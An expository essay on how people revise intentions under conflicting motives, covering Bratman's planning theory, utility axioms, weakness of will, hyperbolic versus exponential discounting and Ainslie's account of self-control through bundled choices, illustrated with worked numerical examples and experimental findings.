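# How agents revise their intentions when motives conflict, and whether one utility function can describe them

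## Intentions, plans and the idea of one utility function

An intention commits a person to a future action and guides her further planning. Yet people abandon many of their intentions before or during the action. Sometimes they have learned something that makes the plan a bad one, but often they have learned nothing new, and a motive that was weak when they decided has grown strong by the time they have to act. Philosophers of action ask what an intention is and when a person ought to stand by it. Economists and decision theorists tend to describe an agent by a utility function, which represents her preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes. Someone who keeps changing her mind may have no utility function, or more than one.

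On Monday Ruth resolves to stay at home on Friday evening and work on a grant application. On Friday afternoon some friends invite her to dinner. She wavers between the two for an hour, then goes. The right description of what happened to her depends on whether she saw the invitation coming, whether she still believed on the way to the restaurant that she ought to be at her desk, and how firmly she had made up her mind on Monday.

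### What an intention does

On Monday Ruth had desires on both sides, for the grant and for company at the end of the week. Most later writers start from the account of the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), whose book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats intentions as elements of larger plans and separates them sharply from desires. For Bratman, a desire is only a potential influence on action. Someone may want to go to the library at noon more than he wants to do anything else then, and still be considering a concert. Once he intends to go to the library, he has stopped considering it. Bratman (1984) also points out, in *Two Faces of Intention*, that we sometimes settle on one of several options that attract us equally. In those cases the intention cannot just be the strongest desire, because no desire is strongest.

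Intentions also differ from desires in that it is irrational to have intentions that one knows conflict. A man who knows he only has time to play basketball or finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but he is irrational if he intends to do both.

Bratman illustrates the account with an example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out in time how to get from the hotel to the airport, or his plan will fail. He cannot take the afternoon limousine, because he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon. A cab and a bus remain. He consults his desires only at this point, weighing speed and convenience against cost. When the time comes, he will normally set off without deliberating again, and until then he will normally not reconsider whether to fly on Sunday.

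A person who intends to do something has settled the question of whether to do it, ruled out incompatible options, taken on the task of working out how to do it, and become somewhat reluctant to reconsider. A plan is a set of intentions connected in this way. It is usually partial, with the details left for later. Ruth's Monday decision might lead her to ask a colleague for the budget figures by Thursday and to turn down a film on Friday, but she need not yet have decided what to write first.

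Why have such states at all, when we could cross each bridge as we come to it? Bratman gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, which people often lack at the moment of action, so it pays to do some of it beforehand. And people need to coordinate, both with others and with themselves at other times. Ruth's colleague will send the figures on Thursday only if he can count on her to use them. An intention that she reviewed every hour would serve neither purpose. (How much resistance to review is rational is a further question, on which Bratman has a detailed view.)

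### The reductionist view

Some philosophers think that Bratman has added an unnecessary state of mind, and that an intention is only a complex of desires and beliefs. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends a version of this view. Ruth intends that the application get finished if three conditions hold. First, she wants it finished. Second, she believes that Friday evening will come and that working then would make finishing more likely. Third, if she came to believe that Friday evening had come, this desire and this belief would start her working with no further reasoning. On this account, the force behind an action is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the probability of satisfying it. When two desires pull in opposite directions, the agent does the action with the greater force behind it.

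The obvious objection is that a desire leaves open what the agent will do, as in Bratman's library example. Sinhababu replies that Ruth makes no other plans for Friday because she believes she will be at home, and people do not plan for situations they do not expect to be in. For example, a man who believes he will not be Pope at noon cannot intend to issue a papal bull at noon. Sinhababu also thinks Ruth's not reconsidering her decision needs no special explanation, since people do not keep reconsidering their beliefs either unless something prompts them.

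Sinhababu then argues against Bratman with a case very like Ruth's. Susie intends to break up with Robert tonight. She knows exactly how he will plead and how he will look, yet when he does plead, she changes her mind. Sinhababu argues that seeing and hearing a thing strengthens the desire for it in a way that merely knowing about it does not, so the relative strength of Susie's desires changes although she has learned nothing. He counts this against Bratman, for whom an intention should hold until new information arrives. The objection is weaker than it looks, because in his 1992 paper Bratman describes an intention's resistance to change as normal rather than exceptionless, and he allows for a change of desire as well as of belief. But the example does give the reductionist a prediction about which intentions will give way. Intentions that rest on steady desires should last, while those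 that compete with desires that grow at the sight of their object should not.

The philosopher Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, bases his objection on cases where people keep their resolutions. A reductionist can say that Ruth stays at home because she has a strong desire to be resolute. Keeping a resolution would then consist in one desire outweighing another, but Holton thinks it doesn't feel like that, because it takes effort. People who have to act against their inclinations in experiments show bodily signs of effort, such as raised blood pressure and pulse. This evidence is suggestive, though Holton concedes that choosing from a long and tempting menu can also feel like a struggle, even when no resolution is involved. His case then rests on the two struggles feeling different, which is harder to measure than the bodily signs.

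Little of what follows depends on who is right about what intentions consist of. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani notes that the designer of an artificial planner can ignore the dispute, since intentions and mere desires play different roles in the design either way. The same is true of people. Sinhababu also distinguishes desires that are ready to produce action from those that are not.

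### Reconsideration and revision

Reconsidering a plan is easy to confuse with revising it, and on Friday Ruth did both. She reconsidered her plan to stay in when she spent an hour treating the evening as an open question again. She revised it when she decided to go out and had to undo whatever she had arranged around it. If she had thought it over and stayed in, she would have reconsidered the plan without revising it.

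Cariani insists on separating the question of when a person should reconsider a decision from the question of how they should rearrange their plans if the decision changes. He imagines someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a Broadway musical in New York when a favourite artist announces a show near Washington. This new option gives him a reason to reconsider, but he needs to cancel the hotel only if he then chooses the concert. A new belief can also prompt reconsideration, as when he learns that the theatre has postponed the musical, and so can a changed desire, as when he has stopped enjoying musicals. The change in desire may be tiny. Sinhababu describes a woman who switches between vodka and tequila several times on the way from her table to the bar, because the two appeal to her about equally and slight fluctuations in desire are enough to change her choice.

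Agents most often revise an intention because they reconsider it and choose differently, so the new facts, options and desires that prompt reconsideration also lead to revision. They can also revise how they will pursue a goal without reconsidering the goal itself. Bratman notes that someone who intends to hit a target and learns that it has moved will change his aim without asking whether to hit it. Similarly, if Ruth's computer breaks on Thursday, she may plan to work at the library on Friday instead, without ever doubting that she will work.

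### What a utility function is

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms under which numbers can represent an agent's preferences. These preferences cover both outcomes and gambles between them, such as a 30 per cent chance of one thing and a 70 per cent chance of another. The axioms can be illustrated with a week when Ruth has nothing due and three ways she could spend an evening: dinner with friends, a film alone, and work.

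1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Offered dinner or the film, Ruth prefers one of them or would as soon have either; an agent that simply cannot rank them breaks the axiom.
2. Transitivity: rankings carry over. If she prefers dinner to the film and the film to work, she prefers dinner to work.
3. Continuity: for three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. There is some chance of dinner, with work as the alternative, that Ruth would swap evenly for a certain evening at the film.
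4. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. If she prefers dinner to the film, she prefers a coin toss between dinner and work to a coin toss between the film and work.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four axioms has a utility function *u* such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The continuity axiom gives a way to find the numbers. If dinner is assigned 1 and work 0, and Ruth is indifferent between the film and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of dinner and a 30 per cent chance of work, the film gets 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of the degree on a thermometer, so it is meaningless to say that she likes one evening twice as much as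 another.

The theorem is about representing preferences and does not describe how Ruth arrives at them, so she need not calculate anything. If one person decides by habit and another by long argument with herself, but they rank every gamble alike, the same utility function describes both. Nor does dinner's higher utility explain why Ruth chooses it, since dinner has the higher number only because she prefers it. Inner conflict alone therefore doesn't show that a person lacks a utility function, because someone can agonise over every choice and still have preferences that fit the axioms. Preferring dinner to the film, the film to work and work to dinner does rule out a utility function, even for someone who feels no conflict.

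The axioms also apply to preferences held at one moment, so they don't require Friday's ranking to match Monday's. Ruth might satisfy all four on both days and still need a different utility function for each. The question is then whether a single function can describe her preferences over the whole week.

### Which changes of mind fit one function

A single utility function can usually describe how Ruth revises her intention when she learns something relevant. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to an evening's work with the application in on time, 4 to dinner with the application late, and 14 to dinner with the application in on time. On Monday she thinks that going to dinner on Friday would make her late with a probability of 90 per cent. Dinner then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5, against 10 for staying in, so she decides to stay in. On Friday morning the funder extends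 the deadline by a week. The probability that dinner will make her late falls to 20 per cent, and its expected utility rises to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 14 = 12. She now goes to dinner, although her utilities are the same as on Monday.

An unexpected invitation works much the same way. If dinner wasn't an option on Monday, she chose the best option she had then, and on Friday she had a better one. Her utility function could have ranked dinner above work all along.

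It is less clear whether one utility function can describe Ruth when her desires change. Suppose that by Friday she no longer cares about the research the grant would pay for. If on Monday she wanted the money only on condition that she would still care, she has learned a fact about herself, which affects her choice in the same way the new deadline did. If she wanted the grant regardless, her Friday ranking belongs to a new utility function.

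In a version of the case with no news, her friends go out every Friday and always invite her. On Monday she knows this, which restaurant it will be, and, from experience, how badly she will want to go by five o'clock. She still prefers that on Friday she should work. Friday turns out exactly as she foresaw, and she prefers to go out. This is a preference reversal, a change in which of two options she prefers, with no new information about either. Monday's ranking requires *u*(work) > *u*(dinner) and Friday's requires *u*(dinner) > *u*(work), so no single assignment of numbers satisfies both.

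One fixed utility function over outcomes cannot describe Ruth's rankings, even if dinner with a strong craving for company counts as a different outcome from dinner without one and gets its own number. Ruth foresaw the craving, so the two evenings she compared on Monday already included it, and she still ranked work higher. The numbers would have to depend on the day she ranks them.

### Akrasia and weakness of will

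We have not yet considered what Ruth believed as she left the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives the traditional definition of weakness of will, or akrasia, as acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement, meaning one's view of which option is best overall. Holton thinks this definition treats two different failings as one. He describes a man who believes that he should give up meat but keeps eating it. If the man cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is akratic, but we would hardly call him weak-willed. We would call him weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time.

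Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. On his account, she is weak-willed if she unreasonably revises a resolution because of those desires. Someone who resolves for no good reason to go two days without water, and drinks after one, is not weak-willed, because her revision is reasonable. Someone who meant to eat at one restaurant and on a whim goes to another is at most fickle, because she has not broken a resolution.

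Ruth could be akratic, weak-willed, or both. If she walks to the restaurant thinking that she ought to be at home, she is akratic, and probably also weak-willed, since she resolved on Monday to resist just this. If she has persuaded herself by five o'clock that an evening off will help the application, she is not akratic, because she is doing what she now judges best, but she has still abandoned her resolution under the pressure it was meant to withstand. If she had never made a resolution, and had only thought on Monday and on Friday that working would be best, going out would be akrasia alone.

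It is doubtful that ordinary speakers use "weakness of will" as Holton does. *What in the world is weakness of will?* reports experimental results that fit neither his account nor that of his critic Alfred Mele, and proposes that the everyday notion is a loose cluster whose use varies with several factors. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, accepts that akrasia and what Holton describes are two phenomena but, unlike Holton, treats akrasia as the central failure and the other as an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it.

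Neither objection removes the difference between the two failings, which bear on utility functions in different ways. Akrasia is a clash between judgement and action at a single moment. An economist who infers preferences from choices will record that Ruth prefers dinner. If she goes out every Friday, her choices may satisfy all four axioms, and the resulting function will not show that she disapproves of them. A function based on her judgements instead would rank work above dinner and wrongly predict that she stays in on Friday. A resolution that she makes and then drops, however, can show in her choices. If Ruth asks her friends on Monday not to ring on Friday, then rings them on Friday having learned nothing new, the economist can observe the reversal without asking her what she thought.

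## Why preferences reverse as the time to act approaches

Ruth's preference for work over dinner can reverse between Monday and Friday even when she learns nothing in between. Shefrin (2025) notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions usually mean something like this: a person puts off a task until tomorrow, and when tomorrow comes she puts it off again. One explanation is the way people discount the future, valuing a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Discounting reverses preferences only for some shapes of the discount function, the rule that gives a reward's present value according to its delay.

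### Strotz on plans that people disobey

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over several years and chooses the plan that looks best to her today. Her future desires and means turn out exactly as she expects. Strotz concluded that she would generally not follow the plan if she were free to reconsider it.

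In his model, a person at date τ chooses her consumption *C*(*t*) at every date *t*, from 0 to the end of the period *T*, so as to maximise

∫₀ᵀ λ(*t* − τ) · *u*[*C*(*t*), *t*] d*t*

Here *u* is the satisfaction she gets at date *t* from what she consumes then, and λ is the discount function, a weight that depends on how far *t* is from the present, τ. As time passes, τ moves forward and λ shifts with it, while *u* stays the same.

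Strotz distinguishes two reasons a date can matter to someone. A person may give extra weight to drinking champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. He may also give the day more weight because it is near, and only this weight can upset his plan, because it grows as the day approaches.

Suppose that in 1956 someone decides how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958, which are then one and two years away. In 1957 they are zero and one year away. She will confirm her decision then only if she still gives the two years the same relative weight, so that λ(1)/λ(2) = λ(0)/λ(1), where λ(t) is the weight she gives to spending t years away. For this to hold whatever the dates, λ must fall by the same proportion with every unit of delay. Strotz proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a person to stick to her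 plans.

Strotz suspected that few people naturally discount the future at a constant rate. He thought most of us are born overvaluing what is near, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan as if our discount rate were constant. He based this on familiar behaviour, such as resolving to start saving next month, not on experiments. Someone who expects to abandon her plan can bind herself in advance, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. Or she can choose the best plan that she will actually follow.

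### Three discount functions

Let *V* be the present value of a reward, *A* the value it would have if it were available at once, and *D* the delay. The exponential function is the one that satisfies Strotz's condition:

*V* = *A* × δ^*D*

The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and equals one minus the discount rate. If δ is 0.95 a day, each further day of delay reduces the remaining value by 5 per cent.

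Psychologists mostly use the hyperbolic function, in a form that James Mazur proposed in 1987:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

A more impatient person has a larger *k*. If *k* is 0.2 per day, the first day of delay reduces a reward's value by about 17 per cent, but the eleventh reduces the remaining value by only about 6 per cent.

Economists often prefer the quasi-hyperbolic function, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson later popularised:

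*V* = *A* if *D* = 0, and *V* = β × δ^*D* × *A* if *D* > 0

The number β, also between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything that is not immediate by the same proportion, and further discounting is at a constant rate. If β is 1, the function is exponential. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) point out in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that the formula does not specify how long "immediate" lasts. The psychiatrist Ainslie (2012) thinks economists adopted the formula more because it keeps the mathematics tractable than because it fits experience, as he writes in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*.

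### A reward of 40 and a reward of 100

Suppose a person can have either a reward worth 40 on a certain day or one worth 100 ten days later. The table gives the present value of each reward, with the reward of 40 first, for three people, one for each function.

| Days before the first reward | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.2 | Exponential, δ = 0.95 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.4, δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 and 20 | 23.9 and 35.8 | 13.1 and 26.7 |
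| 5 | 20 and 25 | 31.0 and 46.3 | 14.5 and 29.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 and 31.3 | 38.0 and 56.9 | 15.7 and 32.0 |
| 0 | 40 and 33.3 | 40 and 59.9 | 40 and 32.7 |

Five days before the first reward, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the 100. Over those five days the value of the 40 doubles, while the value of the 100 rises by only a third, because it is still ten days away when the 40 arrives. Her preference switches when the two values are equal. If *d* is the number of days before the first reward, this happens when 40/(1 + 0.2*d*) = 100/(3 + 0.2*d*), which gives *d* = 5/3. She therefore changes her mind about 1.7 days beforehand, when both rewards are worth 30 to her.

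The exponential discounter never breaks a plan merely because time has passed, however impatient she is. She values the 100 at 2.5 × δ^10 times the 40, a ratio that does not depend on *d*. At every moment, she prefers the 100 if δ is above about 0.912 and the 40 if it is below that. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter values the 100 at about twice the 40 until the day the 40 becomes available, when the penalty on the 40 disappears and she takes it.

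Not every hyperbolic discounter switches either. For these two rewards the switching point is 6.67 − 1/*k* days beforehand, so someone with a *k* of 0.15 or less waits for the 100. However large *k* is, though, she prefers the 100 when the first reward is more than 6.67 days away. A very impatient person can therefore make perfectly sincere resolutions a week ahead. More generally, as Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, observes, any function that is not exponential will make the value curves of some pairs of rewards cross simply because time passes. (The same curves also bear on what happens when a person makes a whole series of such choices at once.)

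If Ruth is a hyperbolic discounter, she values things by the same formula, with the same *k*, on Monday and on Friday. But no single ranking of dated rewards holds for her on both days, because she measures every delay from the day she applies the formula.

### The experiments behind hyperbolic curves

The hyperbola came from research on animals. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported in 1961 that subjects choosing between two streams of reward sample each in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate its rewards are. Ainslie applied this rule to single choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, which led him to a hyperbolic curve. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007) judge that most of the animal evidence, which comes mainly from rats and pigeons, fits a non-exponential function. Ainslie considers the animal results important because a pigeon cannot be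 following a cultural norm or taking a hint from the experimenter.

It is less certain that these tasks measure discounting. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes an experiment in which Blanchard and colleagues offered monkeys a small reward soon or a large one later. In the standard version, a pause after the reward made every trial last six seconds, so taking the small reward saved no time. Blanchard and colleagues could fit the choices with a model in which monkeys try to maximize reward per second but underestimate the pause. A monkey that makes this mistake will look impatient even if it does not discount.

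In many experiments, people make their choices about near and distant rewards on the same day. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) offered a choice between a smaller sum and a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller sum was available at once, 82 per cent preferred it, but when it was 26 weeks away only 37 per cent did. Read and colleagues show that these results do not imply that many of these people would change their minds as the 26 weeks ran out. Suppose someone trusts cash in hand but doubts any promise of later payment. She takes the smaller sum when it is available today, but picks the larger sum when both are doubtful promises. If the promise of the smaller sum still looks good after 26 weeks, the promise of the larger one probably does too, so she has no reason to switch.

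An experimenter has to ask the same person twice to observe a reversal. Ainslie and Varda Haendel (1983) asked 23 patients in a substance abuse programme to choose, early in the week, between a sum of money on Friday and 25 per cent more on the following Monday. On Friday the patients could choose again. Of 30 changes of mind, 26 were towards the earlier payment. Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) had 200 people choose between fruit and junk food a week in advance and again just before eating. Among those who changed their minds, 70 switched from fruit to junk food and 5 the other way.

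Read and colleagues doubt that either experiment shows hyperbolic discounting. Patients who had learned that they could revise their choices may have given their first choice little thought, and they could talk to one another before Friday. In the snack experiment, the experimenters observed that people switched but only assumed that junk food gives more of its benefit immediately. Without evidence for that assumption, hyperbolic discounting could equally "explain" why a person keeps booking a table at a Thai restaurant and then eating at a Greek one.

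In their own experiments, participants chose alone between dated rewards that differed only in size and delay. In the first, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between options such as £20 within a day and £21 in a week. Of 86 changes of mind, 44 were towards the sooner payment and 42 towards the later. In the second, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later they unexpectedly got to choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within the hour. Nineteen switched to the sooner certificate and 20 to the later. Serkan Sayman and Ayse Onculer (2009) had found the opposite of the usual pattern among business students, with 66 switches towards the later reward and 29 towards the sooner.

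How damaging the second result is depends on the discount function. Under Mazur's formula, preferring the $21 at three weeks' distance requires a *k* below 1/259, and preferring the $20 on the day requires a *k* above 1/280. Only people with a *k* between 0.0036 and 0.0039 a day should have switched, so the experiment could hardly have detected purely hyperbolic discounting. On Ainslie and Haendel's terms, the range is much wider, from 0.083 to at least 0.125. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter who chose the $21 at first should have switched if her β was below about 0.95. Of the 66 people who chose it at first, 47 stayed with it, which is hard to reconcile with a large and general penalty on delayed rewards.

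Defenders can also reply, as Strotz and Ainslie would, that people calculate when choosing between sums of money, and so apply what they have learned about being patient. Read and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because it lets the theorist explain away every consistent choice as learned. They also asked their participants for reasons. Several who had switched to the sooner certificate mentioned unforeseen needs, and one woman had remembered her husband's upcoming birthday. Her switch was not a preference reversal in the sense that matters here, because she had thought of something new.

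### Arousal of appetite

In another explanation, time is only an indirect cause. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, attributes impulsive behavior to what he calls visceral factors, such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, strong emotion and drug craving. Each feels pleasant or, more often, unpleasant in itself, and changes how much a person wants other things. As hunger grows, it crowds out goals unrelated to food. It also makes people short-sighted, but in Loewenstein's view only about food, so he expects a hungry person to choose between money now and money later much as she would after lunch.

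He puts the idea formally by letting *v*(*x*, α, *t*) be the value of consuming *x* after a delay *t* when the relevant appetite is at level α. Suppose that a moderately hungry man is indifferent between a small meal now and a large one later, so that *v*(small, α, 0) = *v*(large, α, *t*). If his hunger rises to a higher level α\*, and will be at that level later too, the man prefers the small meal now, so that *v*(small, α\*, 0) > *v*(large, α\*, *t*). Food that is close at hand tempts people because it makes them hungry, so a reward that is just as close but stirs no appetite should not tempt them.

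Loewenstein thinks this explains two facts that a discount function does not. People are far more impulsive about some kinds of goods than others, and a smell or a sight can make them impulsive even when no delay has changed, which is why cookie shops vent baking smells into shopping malls. His best evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with children. A child alone in a room could ring a bell to bring the experimenter back and get a lesser treat, or wait for the experimenter to return and get a better one. Children found it harder to wait when either treat was in front of them, even if it was the better one. They waited longer when they had a photograph of the treats, or when the experimenter told them to think of the chocolate bars as little brown logs.

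The snack experiment partly supports the same conclusion. Of the 50 people who were hungry on both occasions, 39 chose junk food a week in advance, compared with 13 of the 50 who had eaten on both. Present hunger seems to affect even plans for next week. But 23 of the 50 who had eaten both times still switched from fruit to junk food, and only one switched the other way. Hunger cannot explain those switches unless seeing the snacks aroused appetite in people who were already full.

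Ainslie accepts that arousal matters in some cases but not that it explains impulsiveness in general. He points out that people also discount steeply when the reward is relief from boredom or from an unpleasant noise. Loewenstein could count both as aversive states like pain, so these examples are not decisive. The person who always resolves to start saving next month is a better example for Ainslie, because she need not be feeling any strong appetite. Ainslie also objects to later models that treat arousal as the source of β, because if a reward's value can rise whenever something stirs the appetite, it is unclear when to start counting the delay.

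Loewenstein also holds that people give too little weight to cravings they don't yet feel. If Ruth underestimated on Monday how much she would want company on Friday, she may have changed her mind because she learned something about the evening, in which case her preferences did not reverse.

### Giving up on an uncertain wait

Under both explanations so far, a person who starts waiting for a reward and then gives up has changed her preferences. *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* (McGuire and Kable, 2011) shows that she may be acting on the same preferences throughout. Someone waiting for a bus or a job offer doesn't know how long it will take, and the time already passed is evidence about the time that remains.

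In one experiment, 40 people played a ten-minute game in a New Jersey shopping mall. On each turn, a player could wait for 15 cents, which arrived after a random delay, or take 1 cent at any moment and start a new turn. For half of the players, the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds. For the other half, it was usually short but occasionally very long. A quarter of these delays were under 0.8 seconds, half were under 3.6, three quarters were under 15.9, and the rest ran up to 90.

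In the first group, a player who has waited 8 seconds will be paid within 4 more, so quitting is foolish. In the second, a player starting a turn has an even chance of being paid within 3.6 seconds. If she waits 3.6 seconds without being paid, she has only an even chance of being paid within another 12.3. She still wants the 15 cents, but she can now expect a longer wait than when she began.

McGuire and Kable found the best policy by comparing how fast different policies earn money. Suppose a player always quits after *t* seconds. Let *p* be the share of delays shorter than *t*, and *m* the average length of those delays. On average, she earns 15*p* + (1 − *p*) cents a turn, and a turn takes *mp* + *t*(1 − *p*) + 2 seconds, including a two-second gap before the next one. In the first group, the best policy is never to quit, which earns about $11.25 over the ten minutes. In the second, a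 player can earn at least that much by quitting between 1.4 and 3.4 seconds into the wait, so the best policy is to start waiting and then give up.

The players did not know the delays in advance, but they learned as they played. Over the first 11 seconds of a delay, the typical player was willing to wait 9.7 seconds in the first group and 3.3 in the second. The difference remained when McGuire and Kable looked only at turns on which the player had waited at least a second, so refusing to wait at all did not fully explain it. The second group did less well against the ideal, however. Its median earnings were $7.29, compared with $10.69 in the first group, and several of its members kept waiting when it cost them money.

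People can also misjudge when to stop waiting without being impatient. *When to quit* reports a version of the game in which the best policy was to stop after three seconds, and depressed participants who had begun to wait stayed roughly two to three seconds too long. Beliefs about other people also affect waiting. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, children at baseline waited an average of 734 out of a possible 900 seconds for a second marshmallow. After broken commitments, the average fell to 535 seconds in one condition and 394 in the other.

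This explanation applies to many people who behave as Ruth does, and it requires neither changed preferences nor inner conflict. It does not apply to Ruth herself, because she knows exactly when dinner is.

### Telling the explanations apart

When people switch is a clue to why they switch. A hyperbolic discounter choosing between the rewards of 40 and 100 changes her mind more than a day early, before anything has aroused her. Loewenstein argues against the hyperbola by citing a study in which Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said no, and most then changed their minds, but none did so before labour began. This objection doesn't apply to the quasi-hyperbolic function, which predicts that nobody switches until the reward is immediate. The study is also weak evidence because accounts of it conflict. Loewenstein reports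 that women who had given birth before changed their minds too, while Read and colleagues report that almost all of those who did were first-time mothers. If Read and colleagues are right, the women may simply have learned how much labour hurts.

Changing what people can see or smell while keeping the delay the same gives a better test of arousal. Mischel's children did not know how long the experimenter would be away, so some who gave up may have been updating their beliefs about the wait, as McGuire and Kable's players did. But a child who can see the treat has no more reason to expect a long wait than one who cannot, so updating does not explain why seeing it made waiting harder. The effect of feeding people is harder to explain. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) had 50 people who had fasted wait for money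 at uncertain delays, and gave them either a caloric drink or water during some of the rounds. The caloric drink made them less persistent. If hunger made people impatient about everything, the drink should have made them more persistent, and if hunger affected only their patience for food, it should have made no difference.

One could separate uncertain waiting from the other two by asking people what they would pay beforehand to restrict their own choices. Five days ahead, the hyperbolic discounter values the 100 at 25 and the 40 at 20. She knows or can learn that she will end up with the 40 if nothing stops her, so putting it out of reach is worth up to 5 to her in present value. A person who expects a craving may also restrict her choices, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room, if she does not underestimate how she will feel. A player in McGuire and Kable's second group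 who understood the delays would instead pay to keep the option of quitting.

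## How present and future motives bargain within one agent

A hyperbolic discounter who expects to give in can put the tempting reward out of reach while she still prefers the larger one. But people also resist temptations that stay within reach. The discount curve for a single choice does not explain how, since it predicts that she will take the 40 whenever it becomes available. Ainslie argues that the same curve can lead her to wait, without a separate faculty of willpower, if she sees the choice as one of a series.

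### Competing interests

In this account, every reward a person can get sustains an interest, meaning a tendency to seek that reward. An interest is dominant while its reward has the highest discounted value. Ruth's interest in the grant is dominant on Monday, but on Friday her interest in dinner is dominant. Ainslie describes the relation between these interests as bargaining, although they are not separate agents who negotiate.

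Present and future motives can bargain because they do not conflict about everything. Scott-Kakures's (2002) review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* uses the example of the writer John Cheever, who at three in the morning was disgusted by his drinking but reached for the whiskey every noon. Even at noon, Cheever probably preferred a future of sober evenings to one of drunken evenings, but he also wanted a drink now.

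Someone who foresees such a change of preference can prepare for it. She can bind herself, for instance by leaving her wallet at home. She can keep her attention off the temptation or prevent the emotion that goes with it. Or she can adopt a personal rule, a principle that covers a whole category of choices, such as not drinking before nine in the evening. Leaving the wallet at home works even if she forgets why she did it, but a personal rule has to work while she is free to break it and is thinking about doing so.

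### The arithmetic of a series

Suppose the choice between 40 and 100 recurs every 30 days, *k* is 0.2 per day, and the first 40 is available today. The second 40 is 30 days away and worth 40/(1 + 0.2 × 30) = 5.7. The second 100 is 40 days away and worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 40) = 11.1. The third pair is worth 3.1 and 6.7. If she must choose now for the whole series, she can add up these values.

| Pairs she decides together | Always taking the 40 | Always waiting for the 100 |
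|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 51.1 |

She takes the early rewards if she decides one or two pairs together, and waits if she decides three. The 40 is worth more than the 100 only in today's pair, because only today's 40 is close. In the later pairs both rewards are far away, where the hyperbola is fairly flat, so the 100 is worth about twice as much as the 40. Psychologists call the effect of deciding several pairs together "bundling".

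Bundling does not change what an exponential discounter chooses, because the two rewards keep the same relative value in every pair. If δ is 0.9 a day, waiting is worth 87 per cent as much to her as not waiting, however many pairs she adds.

Ainslie thinks that the quasi-hyperbolic function hardly allows for bundling either. He compares two people for whom a reward of 10 is worth 1 at a distance of ten days (his time units are arbitrary). A series of ten such rewards, ten days apart, is worth 3.08 to the hyperbolic discounter and 1.11 to the quasi-hyperbolic discounter. But this assumes that the second person discounts distant rewards very steeply, at about 20 per cent a day. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter of the earlier table, with a β of 0.4 and a δ of 0.98, values the sooner reward at 40 and the later one at 32.7 when she considers one pair, but at 48.7 and 50.5 when she considers two.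 Bundling therefore changes her choice with fewer pairs than it takes to change the hyperbolic discounter's. Ainslie grants that this can happen to people whose long-run discounting is already shallow. He objects that people are born with steep curves, and that a theory of self-control should explain how they become patient instead of assuming it. That is a reasonable demand, but because both functions can produce a bundling effect, the effect alone does not show which one a person has.

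### Just this once

A hyperbolic discounter usually doesn't have to decide for the whole series at once. She can take the 40 today and resolve to wait on the next two occasions, which is worth 40 + 11.1 + 6.7 = 57.8 to her now, compared with 51.1 for waiting every time. Next month she will find the same exception attractive again.

Ainslie's answer is that she doesn't know how she will choose next month, and that today's choice is some of her best evidence. If she takes the 40 now, she has less reason to believe she will wait later. A simple calculation shows how much less she must believe it for the rule to hold. Let *p* be the probability that she will wait on each later occasion if she waits today, and *q* the probability if she doesn't. Waiting today costs her 40 − 33.3 = 6.7. Over the next two pairs, waiting is worth 9.0 more than not waiting. She therefore waits today if

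(*p* − *q*) × 9.0 > 6.7

In other words, a lapse has to lower the chance of her waiting later by more than 74 percentage points, which is a large effect for one choice to have. If nine later pairs are at stake instead of two, waiting on all of them is worth 20.4 more, and a drop of 33 points is enough. The more later choices she believes a lapse endangers, the less it has to lower her chance of waiting on them.

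The inequality also fits a thought experiment by John Monterosso and Ainslie. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse the cigarette. The same is true if the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today. In both cases *p* equals *q*, so abstaining today gains her nothing. She has a reason to abstain only while her future smoking is in doubt.

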